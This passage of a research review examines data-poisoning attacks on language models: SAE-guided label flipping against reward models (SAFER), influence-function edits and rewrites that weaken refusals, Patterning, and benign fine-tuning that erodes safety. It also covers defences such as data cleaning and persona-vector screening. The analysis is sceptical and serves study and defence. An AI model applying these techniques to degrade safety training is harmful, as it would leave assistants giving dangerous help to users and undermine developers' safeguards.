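Shi and colleagues don't test why the reward-based attack is so indiscriminate. A likely reason is that a reward model can score one response far above another for being clearer or more complete, as well as for being safer. Flipping the pairs with the widest gaps then teaches the model trained on them to prefer unclear or incomplete answers along with dangerous advice.

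### How far to trust the numbers

One percentage point of safety is about seven test pairs. For scores in this range, one standard error of sampling is 1 to 1.7 points. SAFER's lead over reward-based flips is 4 to 9 points, so sampling error can't explain most of it. Training also adds noise, because the same data in a different order can produce a slightly different model. The paper reports no repeated runs or error bars, but the random flips are a rough substitute for repeated runs. On the 1B model, safety scores after random flips ranged from 91.89 to 93.24, in no particular order.

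Shi and colleagues report a better check in an appendix, where they test eleven variants of the method on the 1B model, for example with a different number of features. At 0.5% flipped, the published version did more damage than any of the variants. The variants' safety scores ran from 83.38 to 90.68, with a median of 86.49, and one did less damage than reward-based flips. The published score of 83.11 was therefore probably lucky, and a typical fall would be nearer 6 points than 9. At 5%, by contrast, eight of the eleven variants did more damage than the published version. Chat scores stayed above 86 for every variant at every budget. The gain in specificity is therefore more robust than the gain in efficiency, at least when the attacker can flip only a few hundred pairs.

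That specificity was measured only against chat. RewardBench also has a harder chat section and a reasoning section with 1,431 pairs, and Shi and colleagues report results for neither. Most pairs in the chat section are easy, such as a response from GPT-4 Turbo against one from a much weaker model, so a reward model could keep its chat score while getting worse at finer judgements.

Also, 250 of the 740 pairs in the safety score test for the opposite fault, refusing a harmless request because it contains an alarming word. A reward model that had stopped rewarding refusals would do well on these. If the 1B model with 5% flipped got all 250 right, it got only 57% of the other 490 right. The paper doesn't break the score down, so the damage to refusals may be considerably worse than the fall from 92 to 72 suggests.

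### Were the baselines strong enough?

Shi and colleagues took the reward-based method from a preprint of the DPO study discussed earlier, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024). The method doesn't always help outside DPO. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, Rando and Tramèr (2023) planted a backdoor in a reward model and found that choosing pairs by their reward gap worked about as well as choosing at random. In SAFER's experiments, which involve no trigger, choosing by reward gap is clearly better than random, so it is a respectable baseline, though not the best one available.

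The most interesting alternative to using an SAE is to have a language model read the text. In the same appendix, Shi and colleagues ranked the pairs by scores from GPT-4o-mini and flipped the top ones. With 5% flipped, the 1B model's safety score hardly moved, ending at 91.89, while its chat score fell to 76.82. This is weak evidence that an SAE can find the pairs that matter and a language model can't, because they say little about how GPT-4o-mini produced its scores, and a result that close to random flipping suggests that the scores measured something other than what the attacker needed. Shi and colleagues also didn't try a text classifier trained for the purpose. In *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, Entezami and Naseh used one to find pairs involving hate speech, and flipping all of them lowered one small reward model's accuracy from 65.74% to 59.08%. Their models and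 data are too different for a comparison with SAFER.

The comparison also leaves out optimisation methods. Yang and colleagues and Kusaka and colleagues published their work on small sets of flips after SAFER first appeared. But Shi and colleagues cite an older study in which flipping 0.3% of the labels was enough to manipulate a model, and they don't test its methods. They measured an uplift, typically around 6 points of safety, over one score-based method. The uplift could be smaller over the strongest attack that uses no named features, although none of the attacks they tested came near SAFER's specificity.

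### An autoencoder with no safety training

Much of SAFER's lead at small budgets comes from the second stage of SAE training, which uses the preference pairs. Shi and colleagues repeated the attack on the 1B model with a general SAE trained without this stage.

| Method | Safety, 0.5% flipped | Safety, 5% flipped |
|---|---|---|
| General SAE | 91.08 | 73.78 |
| SAFER's safety-tuned SAE | 83.11 | 71.76 |
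| Reward-based, no SAE | 89.86 | 77.70 |

With about 510 flips, choosing labels with the general SAE did less damage than choosing them by reward scores alone. With about 5,100, it caused 90% of the fall that the tuned SAE caused. This may be because the general SAE separates safety pairs from other pairs well enough but ranks the safety pairs poorly, and an attacker who can flip thousands of labels doesn't need the ranking to be right.

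This matters because the SAEs that researchers publish are general ones. They also usually learn from the activations of an ordinary language model, whereas Shi and colleagues' general SAE learned from those of the reward model under attack. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried public SAEs made for Llama 3.1 8B on six reward models descended from it. The SAEs reconstructed the activations well in the first ten layers, but the error grew by orders of magnitude in later layers, probably because reward-model training had changed those layers most.

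Sun and colleagues needed only early layers to stop reward models from favouring responses with headings and bold type. The features for formatting are in the first few layers, and switching off ten features raised accuracy on the hardest part of a benchmark by 7.3 points on average. Safety is more abstract. When Shi and colleagues took their features from a layer only a quarter of the way through the 1B model, flipping 5% of the labels lowered safety to 80.14, which was less damage than the reward-based attack did. An attacker with only a public SAE might therefore gain specificity but lose efficiency, though nobody has tested this.

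She could also train her own SAE. Training the SAE and extracting features for SAFER took about 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card, a tenth of the time spent training the method's reward models. A public SAE would save her some of those hours, but the published method is more useful to her than any particular set of features.

### Deleting pairs instead of flipping them

To clean the data, Shi and colleagues deleted between 2% and 10% of the pairs, starting with the lowest-scoring, and trained new reward models on the rest. Deleting 4% gave the best results. The safety score rose from 92.30 to 94.20 on the 1B model and from 94.86 to 96.46 on the 3B model, and the chat score rose by one or two points.

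The rise of less than 2 points and the fall of 20 are on different scales because the score had much less room to rise than to fall. The 1B model started with 57 wrong answers out of 740, so a perfect cleaning method could have added only 7.7 points, while an attacker starting from the same score could have taken away more than 90. Deleting 4% of the data removed a quarter of the 1B model's errors. The 3B model started with 38 wrong answers, and cleaning removed nearly a third of them.

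Flipping a pair also changes a model more than deleting it does. Shi and colleagues ran the attack and the cleaning separately, so these results concern ordinary annotation mistakes. They did not test whether the ranking can rescue a poisoned dataset, but that use looks more promising for the defender, because flipping a pair's label reverses its score. The pair about the neighbour's lock, for example, would drop from 5.2 to −5.2, at the bottom of the list, provided that the defender's features came from a sound model.

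The cleaning gains are much less certain than the poisoning losses. They amount to 14 test pairs on the 1B model and 12 on the 3B model, and 4% is the best of five deletion rates, picked after seeing the test scores. In the eleven variants on the 1B model, deleting 4% changed the safety score by between −0.5 and +1.6 points, with a median gain of 0.7. Two tables also give different safety scores, 93.38 and 92.86, for what should be the same 1B model with 8% deleted. The 96.46 score doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 740, though every poisoning score does, so it may be an average or an error.

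All ten of SAFER's main cleaning runs, five on each model, ended above the starting score and beat both random and reward-based deletion. The paper doesn't compare SAFER with methods designed specifically to clean preference data. A small real improvement seems likely, but its size is very uncertain.

### From a damaged reward model to a damaged assistant

Shi and colleagues didn't use a poisoned reward model to train an assistant, so their experiments don't show that users would get harmful answers.

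Damage to a reward model can weaken before it reaches the assistant trained with it. Rando and Tramèr tested a backdoor in both the reward model and the assistant, using models of up to 13 billion parameters. Mislabelling 0.5% of the preference data cut the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the trigger from 75% to 44%, but getting the backdoor into the assistant generally took about 5%. One reason is that the attacker doesn't control which responses the reward model judges during reinforcement learning. Similarly, Sanderson and colleagues found in their experiments that flipping the reward model's labels did very little unless the attacker had also poisoned the SFT data.

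A reward model's benchmark accuracy only weakly predicts the quality of the assistant trained with it. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a harder successor to RewardBench, reports PPO runs in which reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on the new benchmark produced about equally good assistants. This suggests that a reward model could lose many points without much effect on the assistant.

But those reward models differed in general quality, and nobody had trained them to prefer harmful responses. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) explains why the kind of error matters. Ranking accuracy counts every wrong ordering equally, but in reinforcement learning some are harmless and a few even help. Measures that weight errors by their harm usually predict better how the final model turns out, although the link can still be weak. SAFER's flips push errors towards compliance with dangerous requests, so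 those errors could do more harm than their number suggests. However, even the most damaged 1B model in the main results still ranked the better response first in 72% of the safety pairs, so reinforcement learning might still reward refusals more often than not.

Model size is another gap, which Shi and colleagues list among their limitations. SAEs do work on larger models. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) trained them on four reward models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, including one poisoned with an attack like Rando and Tramèr's, and found the SAE features more useful than raw activations for classifying preference pairs. But that paper studies unstable judgements and how to reduce them, so it offers no evidence that SAFER's attack would work as well at that size.

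### What the attacker would need

SAFER's experiments give the attacker almost every advantage. She has all 102,000 pairs with their correct labels and can flip any label. She also has white-box access to a reward model trained on the clean data, and the victim trains the same kind of model on the same pairs.

The publisher of a preference dataset comes closest to this, since she can train her own reward model before release, but she doesn't know which model her victims will train. Rankings by DPO score transferred poorly between models, and if rankings by feature transfer just as poorly, SAFER would lose much of its advantage on an unfamiliar target. Feature rankings may transfer better, because a pair that sets a plain refusal against a set of instructions probably registers as a safety pair in any competent reward model, whereas the size of a score gap depends on the details of training.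 Ranking the pairs with one family of models and poisoning another would show whether they do.

An annotator gains far less, because the 510 top-ranked pairs are only one in every 200. She could expect to find about one of them in a batch of 250.

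## Tracing a behaviour back to training examples, and rewriting those examples

SAFER's ranking shows how a finished reward model represents each preference pair. Influence functions instead estimate how the finished model would differ if one training example had been weighted slightly more or had different content. They use calculus to estimate this without retraining the model for each example.

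### The calculation on three numbers

Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and its training data are the numbers 1, 2 and 6. The loss on each number z is ½(θ − z)², and training minimises the average loss. The model therefore learns the mean, θ = 3.

Now give the 6 a small extra weight, ε. Training minimises

average loss + ε · ½(θ − 6)²

At θ = 3, the loss on the 6 has a slope of 3 − 6 = −3, so the extra weight pushes θ upwards. How far θ moves depends on the curvature of the average loss, which measures how hard the data as a whole pull back when θ leaves the minimum. Here the curvature is 1, so

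change in θ per unit of ε = −slope / curvature = 3

Each number has a weight of 1/3 in the average, so removing the 6 means setting ε to −1/3. The predicted change in the mean is −1, from 3 to 2. The actual mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, a change of −1.5.

The prediction falls short because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. Without the 6, the curvature drops to 2/3, and −1 divided by 2/3 is −1.5. This error matters less in a large dataset. For the mean of 1,000 numbers, the prediction for removing any one of them is 99.9% of the true change. The error grows again when many examples are removed together. For a tenth of the data, the prediction is 90% of the true change.

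Editing an example changes the slope of its loss but leaves its weight at 1/3. Changing the 6 to a 9 moves the slope from −3 to −6, so the predicted change in θ is −(1/3) × (−3) / 1 = 1. The mean of 1, 2 and 9 is 4, so the prediction is exact. Changing the 6 to −6 shifts the mean by −4, much further than deleting it does, and the prediction is still exact. This is because editing doesn't change the curvature here, and the slope changes linearly with the number. Neither is true of neural networks, where an edit's predicted effect can be wrong in both size and direction.

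The last step estimates how the change in the parameter affects a measurement of interest, M. Let M be the model's squared error on a new number, 5. At θ = 3, M is 4 and its slope is −4. Changing the 6 to a 9 moves θ by 1, so the predicted change in M is −4, which would bring the error to zero. The true error at θ = 4 is 1. The estimate of M is off, even though the estimate of θ was exact, because M is curved and the estimate uses only its slope at θ = 3.

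With many parameters, the slopes become lists of numbers (gradients) and the curvature becomes a matrix, H, known as the Hessian:

influence of example z on M = −∇M(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L is the gradient of the loss on the example and ∇M is the gradient of the measurement. For an edit, the difference between the example's new and old gradients, divided by the number of examples, replaces ∇L. M can be anything that changes smoothly with the parameters, such as the probability that an assistant explains how to force a neighbour's lock. A high positive score means that giving the example more weight should raise that probability.

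### From one parameter to billions

The plain formula works poorly for neural networks. Barez and colleagues explain that it assumes that H is invertible and that training has reached a minimum, which training rarely does. In a large network, the loss is almost flat in many directions, so the formula divides by curvatures close to zero and gives huge, unstable estimates.

Researchers avoid this problem by instead estimating how the model would change if the example counted for more while the model's weights and its predictions on the training data stayed close to what they are now. The matrix in this version always has an inverse. However, the estimate describes a small adjustment to the existing model, whereas a developer who uses a poisoned dataset usually trains a new model.

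The matrix is also enormous. A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its curvature matrix has a trillion entries. A method called EK-FAC ignores the interactions between layers and approximates each layer's matrix with two much smaller ones, which here have two million entries in total.

Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used this shortcut in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* to compute influence in language models with up to 52 billion parameters. The previous record was a vision model with 300 million. Their estimates were about as good as those from slower methods of computing the same formula. This is evidence that the shortcut computes the formula well, but it doesn't establish that the formula predicts what happens when someone changes the data and retrains.

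### Altered photographs and altered summaries

Poisoning was one of the first uses of influence functions in deep learning. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced the method to the field in a 2017 paper, where they also altered training images to make a classifier confuse dogs with fish. For 77% of the test images, altering two training images was enough to flip the classifier's answer. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Infusion* that the conditions were favourable because there were only two classes, Koh and Liang used exact curvature instead of an approximation, and they held the network's features fixed during retraining. The mathematics in that setting comes close to the example with three numbers.

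Influence-guided poisoning reached text generation in 2024. In *Attacks against Abstractive Text Summarization Models through Lead Bias and Influence Functions*, Thota and Nilizadeh (2024) fine-tuned three summarisation models on 2,000 examples from each of two datasets. They used influence scores to find the most important examples and replaced their summaries with versions that reversed the sentiment or contained abuse. Poisoning 5% of the examples with sentiment-reversed summaries changed the models only slightly, while poisoning 30% skewed all three heavily. The models also began to copy sentences from the source articles instead of paraphrasing them, in one case after only 7.5% of the data had been changed.

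These results show little about whether influence functions help an attacker, because Thota and Nilizadeh don't report what happens when the same number of examples is chosen at random. Their largest attack rewrote half the dataset, and at that size almost any selection method would pick many of the same examples. Their tests across models also lack this comparison. Examples chosen with one model also poisoned the other two, and Thota and Nilizadeh put the success rates within 5–10% of each other, but randomly chosen examples might have done the same.

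### Infusion

Rosser and colleagues published the most thorough test of influence-guided editing in February 2026. Their attacker can read a proxy model and a representative sample of the training data, and can alter 100 to 200 examples. She defines a measurement, ranks the training examples by their influence on it, and uses the formula for edits to find the small change to each top-ranked example that should raise the measurement most. The edited examples do not have to demonstrate the behaviour she wants.

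The first experiments used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cars and ships. Rosser and colleagues trained a small network on 45,000 of these photographs. In each trial, they picked a test image and a target class, edited 100 training images (0.2%) without changing the labels, and retrained the network. They ran 2,000 trials, pairing each of 200 test images with all ten classes.

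The attack raised the target class's probability in every trial, by an average of 23 percentage points. The share of trials in which the target was the network's top answer rose from 10% to 37%. It started at 10% because each image's ten targets included the class the network already preferred. In the 1,800 trials with a different target, the attack changed the top answer 547 times, or about 30%.

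Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the direction of the edits mattered. The choice of examples also mattered, since editing those with the highest influence scores worked much better than editing random ones.

In a comparison with 50 trials per method, Rosser and colleagues replaced the same 100 training images with copies of the test image, labelled as the target class. This cruder attack raised the target's probability more than Infusion did, though replacing a single image this way had a smaller effect than Infusion. When both methods change the same number of images, Infusion is therefore no more efficient than plain mislabelling. Its advantage is that every label in the training data is still correct, as in the image attack by Jian and Yang.

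The retraining procedure also makes the result look stronger than it is. The network had already gone through the original data nine times, and Rosser and colleagues used the edited images only for the tenth and last pass. The effect generally weakened as the network trained longer on edited images, and the longest runs started from scratch, as a developer who downloads a poisoned dataset would. The formula describes small adjustments around one finished model, so it is not surprising that the edits have less effect when training follows a different path.

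The edits transferred only weakly to another architecture. Rosser and colleagues computed edits with one type of network and trained another type on the edited data, using three test images for each pair of classes. The target's probability often rose by 20 to 50 points, compared with at most 10 for random noise. But those figures come from a chart that shows the best of the three images for each pair, so a typical attack had a smaller effect. Edits computed on the simpler network transferred better than those computed on the other.

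In the next experiments, a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, learned to encrypt text by shifting each letter a set number of places along the alphabet. The attacker wanted the model to apply a specific wrong shift. In one case the paper examines closely, this target shift gained more probability than any other wrong answer, but the model stayed confident in the right one. The attack worked better with a 26-letter alphabet than with a 29-letter one, probably because 29 is prime, while 26 has factors that create regularities in the model's internal representation of shifts, which the attack can exploit. Rosser and colleagues conclude that the method mostly amplifies tendencies a model already has. Even this limited success required edits that no real attacker could make, because they changed the numbers the model uses to represent each character instead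 of the characters themselves.

The final test edited words in real text. Rosser and colleagues trained a language model with 8 million parameters on about two million short children's stories. They then edited 100 stories to make the model predict the wrong animal, for example "cat" instead of "bee". Each edit changed about a tenth of the story. The edited stories appeared in the last 1,000 of roughly 300,000 training steps.

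The target animal's probability rose significantly more than that of eight other animals, so the edits were somewhat specific to the target. But the target became more probable than the correct animal at only about 0.1% of positions. Rosser and colleagues attribute this to the larger dataset, poorer influence estimates and the difficulty of making small changes to words, which cannot be adjusted gradually as pixels can.

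The Infusion paper states that there is no good evidence that the attack would survive full pretraining or the alignment pipeline. It suggests that an attacker could in principle extend the calculation to later training stages, but doesn't test this. The attack also needs a proxy model and a lot of computing power, which the paper's impact statement gives as limits on immediate misuse. So far, Infusion reliably nudges a small image classifier, but its measurable effect on language models has almost no practical consequence.

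### Rewriting the response

Editing only a few words may be too small a change. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang et al., September 2026) used influence only to choose which examples to change, then replaced the whole response in each.

The experiments used SFT on 64,000 examples from a public dataset, with four open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. The main behaviour studied was abstention, declining to answer a question that has no known answer or rests on a false premise. It was measured by the probability the model gave to suitable abstentions on 300 separate questions. All the training examples were ranked by their influence on this measurement, and 1,600 (2.5%) were taken from each end. According to the formula, the examples at the top should strengthen abstention and those at the bottom should weaken it.

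Luo and colleagues then changed each group in four separate ways, retraining from the same starting model each time. They deleted the examples, doubled their weight, replaced the responses with abstentions, or replaced the responses with statements of compliance. They made the same changes to randomly chosen examples for comparison, and kept the order of the training data fixed so that reshuffling couldn't explain any difference.

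Deleting or doubling the selected examples had weak, erratic effects. Neither reliably worked better than doing the same to random examples, and abstention sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Other weights did not help. The influence formula is meant to predict the effects of these operations, and it failed to do so here.

Rewriting the same examples had large effects in both directions. The table shows the share of unanswerable questions on which each model abstained after training on the rewritten abstentions.

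| Model | Unaltered data | Random examples rewritten | Top of ranking rewritten | Bottom of ranking rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B | 35.4% | 38.5% | 43.0% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 47.5% | 47.6% | 56.1% | 63.2% |
| Gemma3 4B | 42.0% | 47.5% | 62.8% | 49.3% |
| OLMo2 7B | 46.9% | 50.2% | 59.7% | 63.3% |

Abstention rose 10 to 16 points more with examples from the better end of the ranking than with random examples. With examples from the other end, the gain was 2 to 9 points. An experimenter can tell which end is better only after retraining, and the better end was different for Gemma, so an attacker couldn't count on the larger gain.

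Rewriting an example probably has more effect than deleting it because the rewritten example pushes the model in the opposite direction, as a preference pair does when its label is flipped. Luo and colleagues checked this by recalculating influence with the new responses, and found that the lowest-ranked examples had switched from weakening abstention to strengthening it.

The effects of rewriting lasted through the single pass of SFT, though the pattern varied. Rewriting the top-ranked examples often produced a large early change that then faded. Rewriting the bottom-ranked examples tended to work more slowly, and the effect was sometimes still growing late in training. The effect generally increased with the number of examples rewritten, from 800 to 1,600 to 3,200. Luo and colleagues didn't follow SFT with preference training, so their results don't show whether the change would persist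 in a finished assistant. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, clean preference training nearly erased a backdoor planted during SFT.

The effect of rewriting was also fairly specific. Abstention rose most on the two kinds of question used in the measurement, and much less on subjective or vaguely worded questions. The 1B model's scores on science and common-sense questions hardly changed. Its mathematics score fell by two or three points, but rewriting random examples caused a similar drop. However, the models became somewhat more likely to abstain when they should have answered.

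### Weakening refusals

Luo and colleagues repeated the experiment on safety refusals with OLMo2 7B. This is the closest test so far of whether influence functions help an attacker who wants a less safe assistant. The table shows the results of replacing responses with statements of compliance. Higher scores mean a safer model. HarmBench and WildJailbreak are collections of harmful requests, and the last column averages the scores on these two benchmarks and three similar ones.

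| Examples rewritten | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| Random | 63.1 | 34.6 | 54.9 |
| Bottom of ranking | 58.4 | 47.1 | 54.9 |
| Top of ranking | 41.6 | 33.4 | 45.5 |

Most of the damage came from rewriting examples, not from choosing which ones to rewrite. Rewriting a random 2.5% of the data lowered the average score by 26 points. Choosing examples from the top of the influence ranking lowered it by 35, and choosing from the bottom did no better than random selection. Selecting by influence therefore added at most 9 points to the average drop, and only about 1 point on WildJailbreak. Luo and colleagues give no error margins for these scores, so some of that difference could be noise.

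The damage was also broad. With the top-ranked examples, the model's score on a hateful-language test fell from 95.8 to 78.7, while with random examples it fell only to 93.6. Scores for social bias and hazardous knowledge barely changed. Luo and colleagues think the effects on safety are less targeted than those on abstention because their 300 harmful requests covered so many subjects. An attacker interested only in break-ins could use a narrower set, but nobody has published a test of this.

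Two features of the experiment limit what it implies about a finished assistant. Luo and colleagues measured safety early in training, while the model's refusals were still improving because the dataset contains a lot of safety material. They also filled the altered examples with stock sentences from a short list, which anyone reading the dataset would notice.

A ranking of training examples made with one model can also work for others. The two OLMo models shared 41.5% of their top-ranked examples for abstention and 49.5% of their bottom-ranked ones, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. Luo and colleagues also used the 1B model's ranking to choose examples for the three other models, and rewriting those examples generally still had much more effect than rewriting random ones. By contrast, Pathmanathan and colleagues found that different models shared few of their best preference pairs to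 flip. An attacker who wants to change SFT data might therefore save money by computing the ranking on a small public model, and a defender who wants to strengthen refusals could do the same.

### Working backwards from a wanted structure

Infusion and the rewriting study both start from a model's output. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) start from a structure inside the model and calculate which training data would produce it. They describe this as the inverse of interpretability, which goes from a model's training to the structures inside it.

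Their method relies on susceptibilities, which Baker, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Structural Inference*. A susceptibility measures how much one part of a network responds to a small shift in the training data, such as slightly more legal text. It is closely related to influence, but the measurement concerns the network's internals and not its output. If χ is the table of all the susceptibilities and dh is a small change in the data mix, the change in internal structure is

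dμ = χ dh

Patterning runs this equation backwards. Given a wanted change dμ, it finds

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which picks the smallest change in the data that gives the wanted result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one extra unit of legal text raises some internal quantity by 3 and one extra unit of computer code raises it by 4. To raise it by 1, the formula adds 0.12 units of legal text and 0.16 of code, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1. Adding 0.25 units of code alone would also work, but it would be a larger change overall. Some structures don't respond to any available data, and then no mix will produce them.

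Wang and Murfet tested this on a language model with 3 million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, a mechanism that continues repeated text. If "the cat" has appeared once and "the" comes up again, the circuit predicts "cat". They used susceptibilities to find the words that most strongly engaged the circuit, then changed how much those words counted in training. With a weight of zero, the circuit almost never formed. With four times the normal weight, it formed earlier and usually had three of its key components instead of one or two. The suppression was not perfectly specific, because removing the words also affected how the model responded to numbers, brackets and parts of words.

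A second experiment comes closer to clean-label poisoning. Small transformers learned to classify strings of brackets, and two rules fitted the training data perfectly. A model could check whether the brackets were properly nested, or just compare the number of opening and closing brackets. The rules give different answers only on strings such as ")(", which the training data left out. Models trained on the original data classified such strings correctly 31% of the time on average, and most had learned the second rule.

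Wang and Murfet steered the models using a measure of how precisely the weights must be set for a rule to work. When two rules fit the data equally well, their theory predicts that training will favour the one that needs less precision. They looked for strings that would increase the precision needed by one rule but not the other, and added more of that kind. Both rules give the same answer on all these strings, and the labels are correct.

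As planned, the first set of strings made nesting more demanding and left counting unchanged. All 100 newly trained models learned to count, with an average accuracy of 0.4% on the revealing strings. The second set was meant to make counting more demanding, but it made both rules less demanding, nesting more so than counting. More models did learn nesting, though not for the predicted reason, and average accuracy rose to 50%. Wang and Murfet suggest that their changes to the data were too large for a formula that assumes tiny ones. Removing a third of the data makes the example with three numbers fail in the same way.

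The experiment shows that correctly labelled data can determine which of two rules a model learns, even when both rules score perfectly in training. If the same were true of a rule for refusing requests, a developer who checked the labels and the training loss would see nothing wrong. Whether the result extends to refusals is very uncertain, because the models were tiny, researchers already knew both rules, and Wang and Murfet say that the link between such internal quantities and safety needs more study.

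They also controlled the entire dataset, which only a developer or a dataset's publisher could do. It isn't clear how much the mathematics added, because two further experiments had the intended effect without inverting any equation. In both, they looked at a map of the model's responses and then edited the text by hand. They suppressed one internal structure by collapsing long runs of spaces, and created another by adding long runs of closing brackets.

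### Are the estimates good enough to use?

The most direct evaluation of influence functions on language models is *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024), in which Li, Zhao and colleagues tested them on several tasks and found consistently poor results in most settings. They attribute this partly to errors in approximating the curvature and to fine-tuning that may not have converged to a minimum. They also give a third, more basic reason, which is that a change in a model's parameters need not produce a corresponding change in its behaviour. Better approximations of the curvature would reduce the first problem but not the third.

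Deleting or doubling examples failed in the experiments by Luo and colleagues, which also suggests that influence scores can be inaccurate. Yet the same scores were useful for choosing examples to rewrite, and on the 1B model they worked better than seven other methods, including simpler comparisons of gradients. A large score, whether positive or negative, means that training on the example changes parameters that control the behaviour. The example is therefore relevant even if the sign of the score is wrong. When Luo and colleagues taught the model to abstain more, ranking examples by the size of the score and ignoring its sign worked nearly as well as the signed ranking.

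If influence scores mainly detect relevance, they should be compared with other ways of detecting it. Of the seven methods tested, the most informative comparison is a linear probe for unanswerable questions. The probe added little when the goal was to increase abstention, probably because many of the examples it picked already contained abstentions. When the goal was to reduce abstention, it did better than influence scores early in training, but its lead didn't last. An attacker who wants fewer refusals also wants to reduce a behaviour, and a probe takes far less compute than influence scores. Luo and colleagues didn't test another obvious alternative, having a language model read the examples and pick out the relevant ones.

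How accurate influence scores need to be depends on the task. An attacker who rewrites 1,600 examples can still succeed if hundreds of them were wrongly chosen. Individual scores must be accurate for an investigator who wants to know which document led a model to give a particular answer, or for a developer who wants to delete the few examples responsible for a behaviour. Defenders have tried to improve on plain influence scores for that purpose. Concept Influence, for example, traces training data to concepts inside the model.

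Randomness in training also limits anyone who uses attribution. Barez and colleagues list the order of the training data among the things that make attribution vary from one training run to the next. Luo and colleagues held that order fixed, but an attacker cannot control how a developer shuffles the data. Nobody has shown that changing examples selected by their influence scores works in a model with more than 7 billion parameters, although Grosse and colleagues computed such scores for a model more than seven times that size.

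For now, an attacker who has a whole SFT dataset and wants fewer refusals could probably choose examples somewhat better with influence scores than at random. It is unknown whether the scores would work better than reading the examples.

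## Predicting from activations which harmless-looking data will weaken safety

Reading the training examples helps least when none of them contains anything harmful. Qi and colleagues reported in 2023 that fine-tuning safety-trained chat models on ordinary public datasets can weaken their refusals, even when nobody has tampered with the data. A method for choosing harmless-looking examples that damage safety therefore has to find ones that do more damage than randomly chosen ordinary examples.

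### What ordinary data does by chance

Cao, Lyu and colleagues measured that baseline in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026). They fine-tuned seven chat models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,600 examples from each of five public datasets, and repeated every run three times. They used LoRA, which takes little compute because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. They counted refusal as weakened if the share of their harmful requests that the model complied with rose by at least 10 percentage points.

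Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions and answers, weakened refusal in all 21 runs, by a median of 22 points. Dolly, a similar collection, did so in 18 of 21 runs, and a set of programming instructions in 15. Training on data for a single task, either medical exam questions or the school maths problems in GSM8K, left most models within a few points of where they started. The exception was OLMo-2-13B, where GSM8K raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points.

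Repeated runs with the same model and dataset also differed by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26, so a single comparison between chosen and random examples is weak evidence.

Cao and colleagues trained linear probes on the original models to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied them unchanged to a larger set of 138 fine-tuned models, including some in which all the weights had been retrained. At the last token of the request, the probes separated them almost perfectly in every model, including one that complied with 92% of the harmful requests. At the last token before the answer, however, the activations for harmful requests had moved closer to those for harmless ones. In models whose refusals had weakened, a median of 38% of the original separation remained there, compared with 87% in the others. The more a model's compliance had risen, the less separation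 remained (rank correlation −0.87).

Ordinary data therefore seems to affect the step between recognising a harmful request and refusing it. If a known direction in the activations tracks that step, someone could estimate before training which examples will push the model along that direction.

### Projecting examples onto a direction

Directions can track character traits as well as refusal. In 2025 work from Anthropic, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain description of the trait. Like the refusal direction, the vector, v, is a difference between average activations, in this case for responses that show the trait and responses that don't.

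To predict what a training example will do, the method compares the response in the dataset, y, with the response the model would have written itself, y′:

score = v · [ a(x, y) − a(x, y′) ]

Here x is the prompt and a gives the activations on a response. The score measures how much further along v the dataset's response lies than the model's own response. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a poem, and the dataset's response is gushing praise, at an invented value of 2.1 along a sycophancy vector. If the model's own response would be nearly as flattering, at 1.8, the score is 0.3 and training on the example would change the model little. If the model would have given a measured opinion, at 0.5, the score is 1.6. An example that is harmless for one model can therefore be influential for another.

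Training makes the dataset's response, y, more probable, so the model's responses shift from y′ towards y. The prediction assumes that the trait shifts with them, and that the change carries over to prompts quite unlike x.

Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Concept Influence* that this score is a simplified influence function. They take M in the influence formula to be how far the model's activations lie along v, treat the curvature matrix as if it had no effect, and ignore the details of how weight changes alter the activations. The simplified formula measures how far training on the example pushes the activations along v, and the difference between the two responses approximates that push.

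Kowal and colleagues scored 1,000 examples in 142 seconds with these shortcuts. Influence functions took 1,161 seconds, not counting the time to compute the curvature. A cruder version of the shortcut method, which leaves out the model's own response, took 57 seconds. A developer can run either version on a whole dataset before training and flag the examples most likely to bring out an unwanted trait.

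### How well the predictions hold

Chen and colleagues showed that persona vectors can identify fine-tuning data that will bring out a given trait. Kowal and colleagues then tested the method on four datasets, each half ordinary and half bad. The bad halves contained objectionable opinions, poor medical advice, insecure code and maths answers with mistakes. The researchers ranked the examples, retrained models on parts of each ranking, and had another model rate how "evil" the results were.

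The persona-vector score beat ordinary influence functions when the training data resembled the test questions, as the opinions and medical advice did. It was less reliable when they differed, as with the maths mistakes, and the cruder version sometimes failed to find the bad examples at all. This is a serious weakness for predicting the effects of harmless-looking data, which doesn't resemble harmful requests. Kowal and colleagues got their best results by using influence functions to trace each example's effect on the vector itself, but this took as long as ordinary influence functions.

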